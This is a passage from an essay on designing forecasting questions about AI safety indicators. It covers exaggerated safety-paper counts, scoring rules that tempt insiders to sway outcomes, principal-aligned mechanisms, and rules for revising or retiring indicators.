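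Suppose the 2026 figures are 7% judging by abstracts and 5.6% judging by contents, so 80% of the papers counted by abstract pass the check of their contents. The median forecasts for 2028 are 10% and 7%. If the pass rate stayed at 80%, an abstract figure of 10% would correspond to a contents figure of 8%, so the forecasts imply about 1 point of additional exaggeration. The other 2 points of the gap match the 2026 rate of exaggeration, so they shouldn't be counted as expected gaming.

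Even that point has several possible causes. Forecasters may expect the specialists to become stricter, or expect newcomers who sincerely misjudge what counts as safety work. Different people may have answered the two questions. If the first answer comes from the human check, the second has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, because it combines the sampling errors of the first answer and the pass rate. Few forecasters will have studied a measure with only one past value. Subtracting one median forecast from the other can also mislead, because the result may differ from the median forecast of the gap itself. The publisher can avoid some of these problems by having the same people forecast both answers and asking them directly about the pass rate.

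The gap also does not show gaming that raises both measures. A team that splits one genuine safety study into four papers raises both, because all four papers pass. Someone worried about output inflation would need a different second question, such as how many of the sampled papers a specialist panel thinks made a real contribution.

Donors have already had to choose between easy outcomes and meaningful ones. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes an AI forecaster that assessed 18 grant proposals at three funding levels each. Its makers cared more about a project's impact than about whether it met its stated deliverable. Since impact is hard to measure, they chose to forecast uptake by influential members of the community. Uptake is harder for a grantee to produce alone than a finished report, but if donors published a ranking based on it, grantees would ask influential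 friends for endorsements.

### Forecasters who can influence the result

Most scoring systems assume that forecasters don't influence the outcome, but an employee of a measured company might be able to change the result after forecasting it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this problem. In one of its examples, a company's prediction market on whether it will release a product successfully may give staff a reason to sabotage the release.

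A common scoring rule can reward forecasters for influencing the outcome. A forecaster who gives probability *r* to "yes" scores 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is yes and 1 − *r*² if it is no. The rule is "proper", meaning that people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose the question is whether a company will publish a full outside safety audit by June, and an employee honestly forecasts 10%. She scores 0.19 if the company publishes it by then and 0.99 if it doesn't, so she has an incentive to delay the audit if she can.

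A mechanism is "principal-aligned" if it never rewards actions that harm the principal, meaning whoever runs it. In this example, the sponsor could pay every forecaster an extra 1 if the company publishes the audit. The employee would then earn 1.19 if the audit appears and 0.99 if it doesn't. She still does best by forecasting honestly, because the bonus does not depend on her forecast.

Principal-aligned scoring rules can be expensive when there are many forecasters. Boutilier explains in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) that in the usual market design, each forecaster pays the amount due to the previous one, so the sponsor in effect pays only for the final forecast. But if 100 people could each delay the audit, the sponsor has to remove each person's incentive to do so. Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned and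 prove that, with *n* forecasters, any aligned mechanism costs on the order of *n* times as much in the worst case.

The result requires a sponsor that values some outcomes more than others and forecasters who care only about what the mechanism pays them. The sponsor also makes no decision based on the forecasts; as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes, it only observes what happens and pays. Shi and colleagues extend the model to sponsors whose preferences are uncertain and to forecasters who can take only some actions, and find a similar overpayment.

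For indicators, the condition about the sponsor's preferences causes the most trouble. If the question is about a company's safety compute share and the sponsor treats a higher share as better, an aligned rule would reward an employee for raising the share, including by relabelling product work. The theorem's guarantee covers what the sponsor values only if the question's outcome captures it. The bonus is therefore safer on a question about an audited result than on one about a number the company can adjust.

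Staff rarely meet the condition about forecasters' motives either. An employee's shares in the company may be worth thousands of times more than any prize. If a foundation uses the forecast to set a grant, she has a reason to misreport even if she cannot change the outcome. Boutilier shows how to offset this incentive with a payment, but the sponsor has to know how much the decision is worth to the employee.

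Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation by forecasters with such interests if the decision responds to their forecasts. When a grant rises in a straight line with the average forecast, the worst-case distortion is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/*n*),

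where γ is the forecasters' total outside interest, β is the prize budget, ℓ is how steeply the grant rises with the forecast and *n* is the number of forecasters. Doubling the prize money or the number of forecasters halves the distortion (if the total outside interest stays the same), but making the grant twice as responsive quadruples it. Bribes are different, since a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable for whoever would pay. Wüthrich and colleagues also cite evidence that manipulated prices in prediction markets can persist for 60 days, especially with few traders. The e-print questions on Metaculus, which is not a market, had between 31 and 84 forecasters.

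Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proposes another design, paying experts in something like shares in the sponsor's project and letting nobody profit from its failure. Such payments can reward honesty about the project's expected value, but not about, say, the probability of a particular accident. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between forecasters removes their incentive to steer the sponsor's choice, but such competition doesn't stop an employee from changing the outcome afterward.

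For a question about one company, the simplest protection is to bar its staff and contractors from winning prizes. This loses information, since staff may be the only people who know that a reorganisation is coming. The publisher could pay them a flat fee for written comments, or show their forecasts separately without scoring them. Neither fully works on a platform with pseudonyms, where an employee can tip off a friend.

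The conference question needs a different exclusion list. OpenAI had authors on only 74 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers over eight years. With 25,000 papers accepted, it takes about 250 papers to move the share by one percentage point. Anyone who runs the classifier, judges the sample or sets a conference's acceptance rules has far more influence than a typical AI company employee and should not compete for a prize.

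### When to revise or retire an indicator

Even a carefully written question is useful only while its indicator means something. A publisher who decides case by case when to revise the indicator will face pressure from companies that like the current version and from companies that don't. It helps to publish the triggers for a review before anyone knows whom a change would favour. For the conference share, they could be:

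1. The classifier's share falls outside the human check's margin of error two years running.
2. The proportion of counted papers that pass the reading of methods and results drops by 10 percentage points from its first value.
3. A funder, regulator or index attaches money, rank or a legal duty to the share.
4. A conference changes which papers it accepts or publishes.
5. Three years have passed since the last review.

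A trigger should start a review rather than automatically end the series. Otherwise a company with a poor score could get rid of the indicator by gaming it clumsily. After the review, the publisher can keep the indicator, revise it or retire it. Retiring it means no longer announcing a yearly figure, but the publisher should keep the papers, labels and code available so that others can check the old claims.

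If the publisher revises the indicator, it should score the same papers with both versions for at least two years. Without this overlap, nobody can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the new criteria, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025.

Even with an overlapping year, a publisher can join the old and new versions of an indicator badly. Suppose the old version gives 8% for 2026 and 12% for 2029, while a stricter new version gives 9% for 2029. A common way to join the series is to multiply all the old figures by the ratio in the overlapping year, here 0.75. That puts 2026 at 6% and shows growth of 50%, the same as in the old series, so the join keeps all the growth from the gaming that led to the revision. If the publisher instead runs the new version on the 2026 papers and gets 7.2%, growth to 2029 is only 25%.

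The publisher also has to decide how to resolve questions that are still open when the indicator changes. The fairest rule is to resolve each question using the version named in it, because switching to the new version would penalize forecasters who correctly predicted that the old one would be gamed. The publisher then has to keep running the old version until the last of these questions resolves, even if it no longer publishes the result as a measure of safety research.

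Annulment, which cancels a question without scoring anyone, should be a last resort, though it is normal for conditional questions. Metaculus annulled a question about when artificial general intelligence would arrive if three AI laboratories constrained capabilities before 2026, because the condition was not met. But a rule that annulled a question whenever someone exposed gaming would distort the forecasts. Suppose forecasters think there is an 80% chance that the share will be 9% and a 20% chance that relabelling will raise it to 15% and cause a scandal. The expected value is 10.2%. If a scandal annuls the question, they should forecast 9%, because only the scandal-free outcome will be scored. The published forecast would then leave out the worst gaming that forecasters thought possible.

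Keeping an indicator fixed makes the years comparable but gives people time to learn how to raise it. Changing it often makes gaming harder, but readers can no longer tell whether the world changed or the measure did. For paper counts, the publisher can largely avoid this trade-off, since the old papers are still available and a language model can reclassify them. The tracker's makers have already run one over 55,794 papers. The publisher should therefore revise such a count whenever a review finds serious gaming, recount every earlier year, and keep the old series alongside the new one for forecasting questions that are still open.

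Indicators based on surveys or company compute logs can be impossible to recompute later, since nobody can rerun a survey from 2026 or inspect logs that a company has deleted. I would revise these indicators rarely, run the old and new versions side by side for a long period, and require companies to keep the underlying records from the start. If a review finds that gaming has made such an indicator useless, it is better to end the series with a clear break than to join it to a new one with a ratio that nobody can check.
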